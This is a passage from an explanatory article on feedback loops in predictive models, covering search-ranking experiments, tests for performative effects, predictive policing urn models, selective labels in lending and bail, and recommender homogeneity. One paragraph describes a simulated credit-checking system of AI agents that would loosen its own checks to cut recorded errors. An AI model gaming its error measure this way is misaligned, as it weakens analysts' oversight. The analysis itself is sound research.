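| Adverts and shopping box added and result moved down one place | First | 66% |

The 42% comes from the paper's summary, but its detailed results show the click rate falling from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44%. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, 3.2% of the total. These account for roughly 1,500 clicks divided among the layouts, so the 66% is much less certain than the 42%. The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers inferred the effect of adding boxes from what happened when they hid them.

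In every layout, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Retraining a search engine on clicks from any of these layouts would therefore largely confirm that layout's order, so the authors call all the layouts close to stable. The clicks did contain some evidence that Google's original order was better, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

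The study's main limit is its sample of 85 people. The researchers recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, and all of them used Chrome and knew they were in a study. Thousands of clicks per layout give a precise average for this group, but other users may behave differently. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a drop of two places, which gives the result some outside support. The Bing figures suggest an even larger effect, but they come from only about 600 searches and have wide margins of error.

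The experiment also covers only half of a feedback loop, because it shows that layout changes clicks but not how far those clicks alter the next ranking. Estimating the effect on a business's total traffic takes further assumptions. In the paper's illustration, 80% of the referrals to a rival shopping site come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two places, and the average loss of clicks is four fifths of 66%. Under these assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

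Powermeter relies on the assumption that the layout of one search doesn't affect what a person does in the next. This is plausible for small changes that users don't notice, but the equivalent assumption fails in other settings. For example, a navigation app can send one driver down a side street without causing a jam, but not every driver. Randomising individual drivers would not reveal the jam, so the app's operator would have to randomise whole towns or whole days instead.

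### The checkerboard test

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test for feedback that changes which cases arrive. The test assigns predictions in a fixed pattern instead of using the model's. It divides the values of one feature into blocks, predicts 1 in one block and 0 in the next, and swaps the predictions after a set number of cases.

A lender might approve only applicants with below-average incomes for the first thousand applications, then only those with above-average incomes for the next thousand. If approvals attract similar applicants, each income group's share of applications will grow while the lender is approving that group. A local boom that brings in richer applicants would raise their share in both periods, so comparing the periods separates the lender's effect from the boom's.

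In the standard setting, each simulated run had 100,000 cases, and the predictions swapped every 1,000 cases. The test measured how density changed between the first 100 and last 100 cases of each period, separately for correctly and wrongly predicted cases. It then used a statistical test with a 1% significance level to check whether the two sets of changes differed.

When the simulation contained no feedback, the test raised a false alarm in 0 to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low and add that often only one of the two classes caused the alarm. But at a 1% significance level, each class should produce a false alarm in about 1% of runs, so a rate of 20% suggests that the test's assumptions do not hold in some settings. An auditor could require an alarm from both classes, but would then miss loops that affect only one.

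Short periods make feedback harder to detect because it has too little time to build up, and faint feedback is hard to detect for the same reason. In a set of runs with a self-defeating loop, the test raised an alarm 10% of the time with no feedback, 4% at the weakest level, 50% at ten times that level and 100% at a hundred times. Alarms were no more common at the weakest level than with no feedback, so an alarm is not evidence of feedback that weak. Longer periods help only up to a point. Detection gets much worse if sudden outside changes come more often than the swaps, and a group of cases that drifts from one block to another within a period can look like feedback.

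The paper also reports tests on three real datasets with simulated feedback added. Detection was nearly perfect for loan applications and water quality, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. This matters because many institutions build models to predict rare events. No real dataset with known feedback was available, so it is unclear which of the simulated strengths, if any, resembles the feedback at an actual bank or website.

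### Testing outcomes before deployment

The checkerboard tests for changes in who turns up, but in the bank's original problem, a higher rate changes what happens to the same customer. Two of the same researchers, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), later published a test for this effect in *Actions Have Consequences*. They assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, let people act on it, and compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. An institution can run the test while it is still collecting training data, before it has a model that could do damage.

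They also derive how many cases the test needs. If s is the sum of the outcome rates in the two groups and d is the difference between them, the minimum number in each group at the usual 5% significance level is:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

In the bank example, the rates were 20% and 23%, which gives a minimum of about 1,440 customers in each group. With exactly that many, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a common target in medical trials, the bank would need roughly twice as many. The number grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a rise from 20% to 20.5%, even half the time, takes about 50,000 customers in each group.

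Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that a test cannot detect on a given budget "regions of indistinguishability". An institution that tests 300 people and finds nothing has ruled out only large effects, so it should also report the smallest effect it could have found. The simple test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone alike. If a high risk score brings help to some pupils and discourages others, the two effects may cancel out in the average. Estimating them separately requires more data and more modelling choices.

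These sample sizes apply to a single comparison made before the model is in use. When an institution keeps retraining on data that its own model has shaped, the usual margins of error no longer apply directly. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for the model's parameters in this case.

### The cost of arbitrary predictions

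Both of these tests require an institution to give people predictions that it has no reason to believe. In a web search, users lose a few seconds looking further down the page, but even there their tolerance is limited. The Commission's case included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users reacted to the worse results. In a hospital, a random prediction of death could lead doctors to give comfort care to someone they might have cured, and no gain in knowledge about the model would justify that.

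The checkerboard is especially demanding because it works badly when only a small share of cases follow the pattern. In simulations, detection dropped noticeably when a consistent cutoff rule handled only a quarter of the cases. A random guesser could handle up to three quarters before the same happened, but deployed models do not guess at random. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases over to the model, so most of the harm falls on the people who arrive first. The test can also create the problem it is meant to detect. If letting fraud through attracts more fraud, deliberately approving suspicious payments during the test will increase fraud.

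Lending lies between these extremes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) cites regulation as the reason lenders do not assign interest rates at random to learn their effect. The Mexican bank in the earlier experiment did assign rates at random, so regulation does not always prevent it. However, the bank varied only a price and did not label safe customers as risky.

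An institution can reduce the harm from randomising by doing it only where the model's evidence barely favours one decision over the other, such as for applicants close to the approval cutoff. The results may not hold for anyone else, though. It can instead withhold the predictions from a random group, the holdout set discussed in a later section. This avoids false predictions but leaves some people without a useful warning.

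### Inferring the effect from past records

Without an experiment, the obvious approach is to train a second model to forecast outcomes from both the features and the old model's predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang call this "predicting from predictions". If it works, the bank can enter a different prediction for the same customer and see how the estimated risk of default changes. Whether it works depends on how the old model produced its predictions.

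Suppose default risk depends on a customer's debt score, x. A bank's old model always predicted a risk of 0.5x, and customers did default at that rate. Debt alone may explain this, or the prediction may also affect defaults, with a true rate of 0.2x plus 0.6 times the prediction, which also comes to 0.5x. Both explanations fit the past data equally well, and more data collected under the old model can't distinguish them. But if the bank switches to a model that predicts 0.8x, defaults stay at 0.5x under the first explanation and rise to 0.68x under the second.

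The difficulty is that the old model gave everyone with the same features the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that the effect of a prediction cannot in general be worked out from such records, and then identify three situations in which it can:

- **The old predictions contained some randomness.** Some organisations add noise to protect privacy, for instance. Two customers with identical features then received different predictions, and the records amount to a small experiment.
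- **The old model was more complicated than the real link between features and outcomes.** If debt raises default in a straight line but the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the defaults must come from the predictions.
- **The old model sorted people into categories.** Applicants just above and just below a cutoff are almost alike but got different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff reveals the effect.

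Randomness is the safest of the three because it needs the fewest assumptions about people, although small amounts of noise support conclusions only about models whose predictions are close to the old one's. The second situation is harder to trust because the bank would have to know that the real link is simpler than its model, and it cannot confirm this from its records. If default follows a curve, the bank will wrongly attribute to the model a pattern that was true of its customers all along.

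Cutoffs are common in practice. In a study of search advertising, Narayanan and Kalyanam used one to compare adverts in the first and second positions. Moving from second to first place raised an advert's clicks per showing by 0.0048, or 21% of the second-place average of 0.0233. Hardt and colleagues use this result to put a lower bound on the search engine's performative power without a new experiment. To extend such a result to people far from the cutoff, the analyst has to assume that the prediction has the same effect on everyone.

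Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested their method on US census records to which they had added a simulated effect of predictions on outcomes. When the old model was a simple linear formula, the second model put all its weight on the old prediction and none on the features. It then forecast the results of a new model less accurately than a method that ignored feedback. When the old model was more complex, or its predictions were noisy or rounded, the second model did about as well as one trained on the new conditions. Accuracy still fell as the new model moved further from the old one, so they advise changing a model in small steps and checking the forecast each time.

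These tests require a record of the model's predictions. Many organisations store a customer's features and the eventual outcome but overwrite the score when they replace the model. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that public research datasets rarely include predictions either. An institution should save each person's score, the model version and any random choice involved, since it may be impossible to reconstruct them later.

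The record should also include what people did with the prediction. For example, from 2012 to 2023 Wisconsin ran an early-warning system that scored public school pupils in the middle grades on their risk of dropping out. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, Perdomo and co-authors evaluated the system using a method called predicting from predictions. If the warnings had helped, a high risk score should have made dropping out less likely than the pupil's features alone would suggest. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no rules for acting on a score and did not systematically record what they did. An analyst who finds no effect therefore cannot tell from the records whether schools ignored the warnings or gave help that failed.

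Records that follow the same people over time can also help test whether a model is changing behaviour. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) studies platforms that keep adjusting to what users consume. Suppose a film release makes some people watch more science fiction for a week, and the site responds by recommending more of it. Their later viewing contains information about the effect of the recommendations. The method relaxes the usual requirement that similar people must have received different treatment, but it needs outside events that shift what people consume and an algorithm that responds to those shifts in a suitable way.

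The basic method of predicting from predictions assumes that a prediction changes only the outcome of the person it concerns. It does not cover borrowers who rearrange their accounts to get a better score, because their features change too. It also does not fully cover pupils who influence one another, since changing one pupil's score may have little effect even when changing the whole class's scores has a large one.

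### The feedback-loop clause in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some developers to deal with these loops. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with suitable countermeasures.

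The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider, while one that buys a model is a deployer, with lighter duties such as monitoring the system and keeping its logs. A deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, several uses in education and some in policing. It does not include ordinary search engines and video recommenders, so the clause does not cover the kind of system that Powermeter provides evidence about.

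The phrase "continue to learn" is less clear when applied to a model that staff retrain every quarter and leave unchanged between releases. A provider who reads the phrase narrowly still has to comply with Article 10, which requires examining training data for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Because the dates have already changed once, providers should check them in the current consolidated text.

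The Act does not prescribe a test. A log of drift alarms would be weak evidence, because the provider cannot tell from it whether the model caused a change, and it may stay empty while a self-fulfilling loop runs. For stronger evidence, the provider would describe each route by which outputs could return as training data, use random variation or a cutoff to estimate the model's effect on behaviour, and report the smallest effect the test could have detected. Because the clause concerns biased outputs, the provider should also estimate the effect separately for the groups that the bias might harm. It would then need to show what it did about any loop it found, and repeat the measurement to see whether the remedy worked.

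The EU AI Act generally requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a borrower may take much longer to default. A bank that deletes its predictions after this legal minimum cannot link later defaults to the scores its customers received.

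## When the model decides which cases are recorded

Even a bank that keeps every score has no repayment record for the applicants it refused. Similarly, police know little about crime in streets they rarely patrol, apart from what residents report. This selective recording can distort a model's training data even when the model has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

Retraining corrects some of the model's errors but not others. If a bank's model underestimates the risk of a group of applicants, the bank lends to them, some default, and the next model's estimate rises. If the model overestimates their risk, the bank turns them away and never collects the data that would reveal the error. In policing, forecasts that are too low tend to go uncorrected, because they keep patrols away from places where officers would have recorded more crime.

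### One officer and two areas

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where more will occur. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, work out what happens when the crimes that patrols discover go back into the records. Their model is an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. A single officer visits one of two areas each day. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in Area A and black balls for crimes recorded in Area B. Each day goes as follows:

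1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and goes to the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Each area's share of patrols should match its share of crime. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in Area A and 11% in Area B, so Area A should get 47.6% of patrols. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, 47.6% of the first new balls will be red on average, which matches the target. But once red balls make up 47.6% of the urn, the officer goes to Area A less often, and only 45.2% of the new balls are red. The difference in crime now affects the records twice, because Area A has less crime and because it gets fewer visits. Whatever the current mix, the share of red among new balls is lower than the share already in the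 urn. Ensign and colleagues prove that the patrols end up entirely in Area B.

The proof concerns the very long run. Old balls never leave this urn, so the mix changes slowly, and the number of black balls must grow roughly 2,000-fold before the ratio of red to black halves. The mix changes much faster in a system that discards old records. If a police force divided each month's patrols in proportion to only the previous month's discoveries, the ratio would fall to 10/11 of its previous value every month, and after two years Area A would get about 9% of patrols.

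When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each one gets settles at a level that depends on chance and on the balls the urn started with. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Even after decades of patrols, the officer might not be able to tell from the records that the areas have the same crime rate.

### Adding residents' reports

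Police data also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in Area A and 30% in Area B, so Area A's fair share of patrols is 25%, and suppose that both reports and discoveries follow the true rates. Let x be Area A's share of patrols, and let w_d and w_r be the weights that the system gives to discoveries and reports. The average weight of new records per day is then:

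Area A: 0.10 × (w_d × x + w_r)

Area B: 0.30 × (w_d × (1 − x) + w_r)

The patrol split stops changing when Area A's share of the new records equals its share of patrols, x. If discoveries and reports have equal weight, this condition becomes 2x² − 6x + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 gives Area A 17.7% of patrols instead of 25%. If discoveries weigh nine times as much as reports, Area A gets only 4.7%.

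So reports keep some patrols in Area A, but they don't make its share fair. In this model, the share is nearly right if discoveries count for very little, if the areas have similar crime rates, or if almost all the crime is in one of them. Ensign and colleagues point out that a forecast is least useful when crime rates are similar.

### Discounting what patrols find

The distortion arises because the number of discoveries in an area depends on how often officers patrol it as well as on how much crime there is. To remove the effect of patrols, Ensign and colleagues randomly discard some discoveries before they reach the model. The chance of keeping a discovery equals the share of patrols that went to the other area. If 90% of patrols go to Area A, each discovery there has a 10% chance of being kept, and each discovery in Area B has a 90% chance.

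Writing a and b for the true crime rates, the discoveries that remain enter the data at these rates:

Area A: x × a × (1 − x)

Area B: (1 − x) × b × x

Both lines contain x(1 − x), so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves a to b, the true ratio. With rates of 10% and 30%, a quarter of the new records come from Area A however the force currently divides its patrols, so Area A's share of patrols moves towards 25%. To avoid discarding records, a force can instead divide each discovery's weight by the chance that an officer visited the area that day. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

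Residents' reports need no discount, because they don't depend on patrols. Adding them to the discounted discoveries multiplies both areas' crime rates by the same factor, w_d × x(1 − x) + w_r, so the ratio is still correct. Ensign and colleagues also give more weight to reports from whichever area the officer did not visit. This isn't needed to correct the ratio, and with equal weights it would change Area A's share in the example to about 30%.

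The researchers tested the repair with estimates of daily drug use in parts of Oakland, California. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most. In 1,000 simulated runs of the urn using discoveries alone, the patrols converged on the top area, while the repaired urn settled near the fair split. The researchers then applied the repair to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells forecasting software to US police. Without the repair, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not converge to the right ratio. The repaired algorithm's forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around that ratio.

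The repair would be harder to apply in a real police force than in the simulation. The simulated force chose where to patrol by a weighted coin toss, so each area had some chance of a visit. Police normally use PredPol to send officers to the places with the highest forecasts, and discounting can't recover crimes from places that nobody visits. The force would have to patrol some lower-ranked places at random and record the probabilities it used. Even then, the repair gives the true ratio only if officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere and residents are equally willing to report it. If people in one area don't trust the police enough to call them, the corrected data will still understate crime there.

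### The Oakland simulation

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) estimated drug crime in Oakland without relying on police records. It combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey that asks people about drug use. By this measure, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Police records of drug crime for 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many records as the areas outside them.

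Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 to see which places it would have marked for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This result shows only that the forecasts reproduced the pattern already in the records. The simulated patrols added nothing to those records, so there was no feedback.

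In a second run, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places widened over the year. The simulation shows that the algorithm would amplify such an increase, but not whether the increase would occur. Oakland's police had turned the software down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, so nobody could compare the simulation with the results of using it there.

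PredPol's main objection was that it does not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that this was because enforcement of drug laws can vary between neighbourhoods and officers. This defends the product but accepts that records of discretionary enforcement make poor training data. Lum replied to this and other criticisms in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, a human rights research group. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare police records with health surveys. Critics also noted that the estimates place drug use at home, though people don't always use drugs there. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that studies find most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. Her stronger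 point is that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates were wrong, because it depends only on police finding extra crime where they are sent.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses arrests from a randomised trial on real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm that Lum and Isaac later studied or from a police crime analyst, and officers did not know which.

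The racial and ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests were also similar, except for a slight fall in Southwest that was close to statistical significance. Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per crime were no higher.

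| Division | Analyst days | Algorithm days | Arrests per 100 crimes in analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes in algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, so an independent replication would be worth having, though random assignment makes the comparison hard to bias.

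The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods for years. If both used the same skewed records, arrests would look alike on days when the algorithm directed patrols and days when the analysts did. The study could not show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased, and it had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

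The trial also did not test the runaway loop. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves, so its data contained few of the patrol-discovered crimes that drive the loop in the urn model. If patrols deter these crimes, reports from the patrolled places will fall and so will the next forecasts, which is the opposite of what happens in the urn model. The daily random draw would also have hidden a loop that developed slowly. Crimes from algorithm days and analyst days went into the same police database, so any distortion would have built up under both methods. Researchers would have to assign whole divisions to one method for a long period to detect it.

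The urn and the Oakland simulation make a good case against training on discovered crime, while the trial suggests that forecasts based on victims' reports did not change who was arrested over a few months. In a 2014 survey that Motherboard cites, 38% of police departments said they already used predictive policing, but some, such as Richmond in California, later cancelled their contracts. Evidence from everyday use is scarce. When The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed forecasts that PredPol had issued, it noted that few independent studies of such software had been done because the companies had not released their raw data. An audit of a system in use would need the system's forecasts and records of where officers went and whether a resident or an officer first reported each crime.

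### Applicants who never got a loan

A police force can usually send an occasional patrol to a quiet area, but a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

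The gap makes it hard to tell whether a model would decide better than people do. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record to see whether the model would have avoided a bad loan. But it had no repayment records for people whom the officers had refused, so it could not test whether the model would find good borrowers among them.

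The harm from the missing outcomes depends on why the bank refused people. If it followed a fixed formula based on recorded features, accepted and refused applicants with the same features would repay at the same rate, where both exist. But staff also act on information that nobody records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all applicants with irregular incomes have a reliable guarantor, and loan officers approve only those. If 10% of them default, the model will learn that irregular incomes carry a 10% risk. If the bank then automates its decisions without recording guarantors, it will also lend to the other half, whose risk might be 30%.

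Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted applicants can produce a very poor model even if lending changes nobody's behaviour. In their example, everyone would repay, but the model is too simple to raise one group's score without lowering the other's. One group makes up nine tenths of applicants. With complete data, the best compromise is to give everyone the same score. But if the model starts out even slightly in favour of the minority, the bank lends only to them, they all repay, and retraining pushes their score to its maximum and the majority's to its minimum. A more flexible model could score the groups independently, but it would still have no data on the majority.

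Testing a model only on accepted applicants hides such failures. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this makes a credit model look more accurate than it will be on all applicants, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites similar findings for measures of fairness. The choice of measure also affects whether lending to rejected applicants appears to help. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) reports experiments on three real datasets in which accuracy was higher when the lender never lent to rejected applicants, but the quality of the rejections improved when the lender approved a few of these applicants to see what happened.

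### Recovering the missing outcomes

An institution can try to fill the gap with better statistics, with new data, or with differences between its own decision makers.

| Remedy | Main cost | What has to be true | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed | Little, if the institution has recorded those chances | The recorded features explain who was accepted | Kinds of people whom the institution never accepts |
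| Accept some cases at random | Losses on bad loans, and harm to the people who cannot repay | Staff follow the random draw | Cases that are too dangerous to accept |
| Compare lenient and strict decision makers | No added risk, but many cases per decision maker | Cases reach decision makers more or less at random | People whom even the most lenient would refuse |

Weighting is the method behind the repaired urn. If a bank accepts one in five applicants of a certain kind, each of them counts five times in training, once for themselves and four times for the similar people the bank refused. This fails when the bank uses a hard cutoff, because nobody below it has any chance of acceptance. *Hidden Tails (2026)* uses the 2012 records of the online lender LendingClub. Of 390,644 applications, 46% had a credit score below the minimum of 660 and another 6% had no usable score. LendingClub made no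 loans to either group, so more than half of the applicant pool had no borrowers to weight.

More elaborate methods have the same problem. A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a prediction of the missing outcomes, and it generally works if either part is right. But in a lending simulation with a hard cutoff, Valdrighi and colleagues found that a model retrained this way got steadily further from the correct answer. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines a correction for decisions based on unrecorded information. The correction requires a feature that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger case, and found no suitable feature in either. This problem is general, because a bank that wants to predict repayment will already use any feature that helps.

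Lenders have long tried to guess how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version labels these applicants with the existing model and trains a new model on the labels, so the new model can repeat the old one's errors. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, limit this risk by labelling only some of the refused applicants, chosen with a method that detects unusual cases. Lenders rarely approve loans at random, but Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of small loans approved this way and used it to test such methods. They concluded that reject inference improves credit models only modestly. Better estimates of how a model would perform on all applicants helped more, raising profit by about 8% when used to decide what share to accept.

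Guessing the missing outcomes in bail cases also raises a legal problem. A developer could label every detained defendant as someone who would have missed court, but that would record the judges' suspicions as facts. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling these cases in data from Pennsylvania and evaluates both the legal legitimacy and the performance of each.

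Valdrighi and colleagues use data on similar people who did get loans to estimate the lowest and highest plausible chance that each refused applicant would have repaid, rather than guessing a single outcome. They then train the model to do well in the worst case within that range. In their simulation, its results stayed close to those of a model trained on everyone's outcomes. The method depends on knowing how sharply the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, which can't be estimated below the cutoff from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

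### Paying for random acceptances

Random acceptance ensures that no unrecorded impression affects who is approved, which the other methods have to assume. If a bank approves 4% of the applicants below its cutoff by lottery, each person approved this way can represent 25 of those applicants. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to measure how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost.

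Approving that percentage could still be expensive for a lender that refuses most people. LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications in 2012 and made 53,367 loans, so approving 2% of the rejections would have meant about 6,700 extra loans, or one for every eight it made. But the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of random loans, not on the percentage. If 30% of the rejected applicants would default, a lender could estimate that rate to within about three percentage points from 1,000 random loans, which is 0.3% of LendingClub's rejections. Separate estimates for particular groups would require more loans.

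*JUBILEE (2026)* estimates the cost of a different kind of random choice in a simulation of debt collection. Making 8% of decisions at random lowered the system's average score by 0.5–0.6%, or about $1.50 per decision. The score measures expected results in a simulated market, so a real lender would have to work out its own losses. The lender should also count the harm to borrowers, because someone who defaults on a randomly approved loan is left with a debt and a damaged credit record.

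Checking a random sample is easier when an investigation can reveal the right answer without anyone taking a risk. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface (2026)* describes a simulated credit process in which AI agents check companies' ownership, and the system revises its own rules in response to errors. Analysts review every case that the agents flag but only 5% of those the agents clear. They therefore find all the false alarms and about one in 20 of the missed problems. If the system revised its rules to reduce recorded errors, it would tend to make the checks too lax. Counting each miss found in the 5% sample twenty times would correct the imbalance on average, although a batch of 500 cases may contain too few misses for a reliable estimate.

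### Learning from lenient judges

Courts cannot randomly release dangerous defendants to improve a dataset, but some judges already release more people than others. If cases reach judges roughly at random, a lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of defendant a stricter judge would have detained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to test a model. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. They take the 90 whom the lenient judge released and remove the ten whom the model rates as riskiest. The remaining 80 were all released, so their outcomes are on record. If 12 of them missed court, compared with 16 of the 80 whom the stricter judge released, the model did better at the same rate of release. The test cannot assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge, or one that would release any of the ten whom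 that judge detained.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) use differences between judges in New York City to estimate how often defendants would commit misconduct before trial if a judge released nearly everyone. This gives an average risk for white and for Black defendants that does not depend on whom the judges chose to detain. The estimate is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because it then requires less extrapolation.

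Newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, shows that randomly assigning cases to two groups of decision makers makes it possible to measure exactly which group decides better, despite the missing outcomes. A bank could use this method to compare loan officers with and without a model's advice, but it could only give a range for how the model would do on its own. If the model would approve 60 applicants whom the officers refused, anywhere from none to all 60 might default. Records from two groups of officers with different standards can narrow this range, because one group may have approved the kind of applicant that the other refused. The resulting range is narrower than one from a comparison with the most lenient group alone.

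These calculations assume that an approved loan turns out the same way whoever approved it, which is reasonable if every borrower gets the same terms. But a model that also sets the interest rate may offer an applicant different terms than an officer would have, and the officers' records do not show how the applicant would have repaid the model's loan.

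## When a system decides what people see and read

A recommender system ranks items such as videos, songs or products for each visitor, and usually learns from what earlier visitors chose. A site has no record of how people would have responded to items it never showed them, just as a bank has no repayment record for the applicants it refused. The site's records of the items it did show can also mislead, because clicks depend on how often people saw an item as well as how much they liked it.

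Suppose a site has two films that people like equally, and one in five visitors who see either film on the home page clicks on it. On the first day, by chance, the site shows film A to 600 visitors and film B to 400. A gets 120 clicks and B gets 80, so a model that measures preference by the number of clicks will rate A above B by three to two.

A's share of later showings depends on how strongly the site favours the leader. If the site divides the next day's showings in proportion to clicks, A keeps 60% of them, and each day's data will seem to confirm a lead that arose by chance on the first day. If it uses the square of the clicks instead, A's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

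Dividing clicks by showings would fix this example, since it gives 20% for both films. Real sites are harder to correct because they choose films for each viewer. The people who saw a film are mostly those the model expected to like it, so their click rate may not hold for anyone else. A film's position on the page also affects how many clicks it gets, as the Powermeter experiment showed for search results by moving Google's top result down one place.

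The same mistake can make people with different tastes seem alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of one viewer who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. If the site recommends a drama to both and both rate it highly, it recommends more dramas, and they rate those highly too. The site never recommends horror or science fiction, so the model treats the two viewers as having the same taste.

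### Do recommendations make people more alike?

Most later work starts from the simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). Ten new items appear at each step, and each of 100 simulated users picks one item. The users have a good idea of what they like, but they also favour items near the top of the list. They multiply each item's appeal by n^−0.8, where n is its place in the list, and pick the item with the highest result. A user will choose the tenth item over the first only if it is more than six times as appealing.

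The researchers tested four standard recommenders. One ranked items by overall popularity, one matched items' attributes to each user's past choices (content filtering), one used the choices of a user's social contacts, and one inferred hidden tastes from the pattern of who chose what (matrix factorisation). For comparison, they added a random recommender and an "ideal" one that used everyone's true preferences. In some runs they trained each recommender once, halfway through 100 steps. In others they retrained it at every step after the tenth.

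Chaney and colleagues measured sameness with the Jaccard index, the number of items two people both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people have each watched ten films and share five, the index is 5/15, or a third. They paired each user with the one whom the recommender rated as most similar, then compared the pair's index with what it would have been under ideal recommendations. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so only the excess counts as a distortion.

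After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users too alike, and the excess kept growing without making them better off. Users who got the least value from their choices generally had the most excess overlap with others.

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) found in *Simulation as Experiment* that this result depends on how the simulation pairs users. When rebuilding the simulation, they assumed that each user's partner was the person with the most similar true preferences. This changed only one line of code among hundreds, but it reversed the finding for two of the recommenders, matrix factorisation and content filtering, which now made users less alike than ideal recommendations did.

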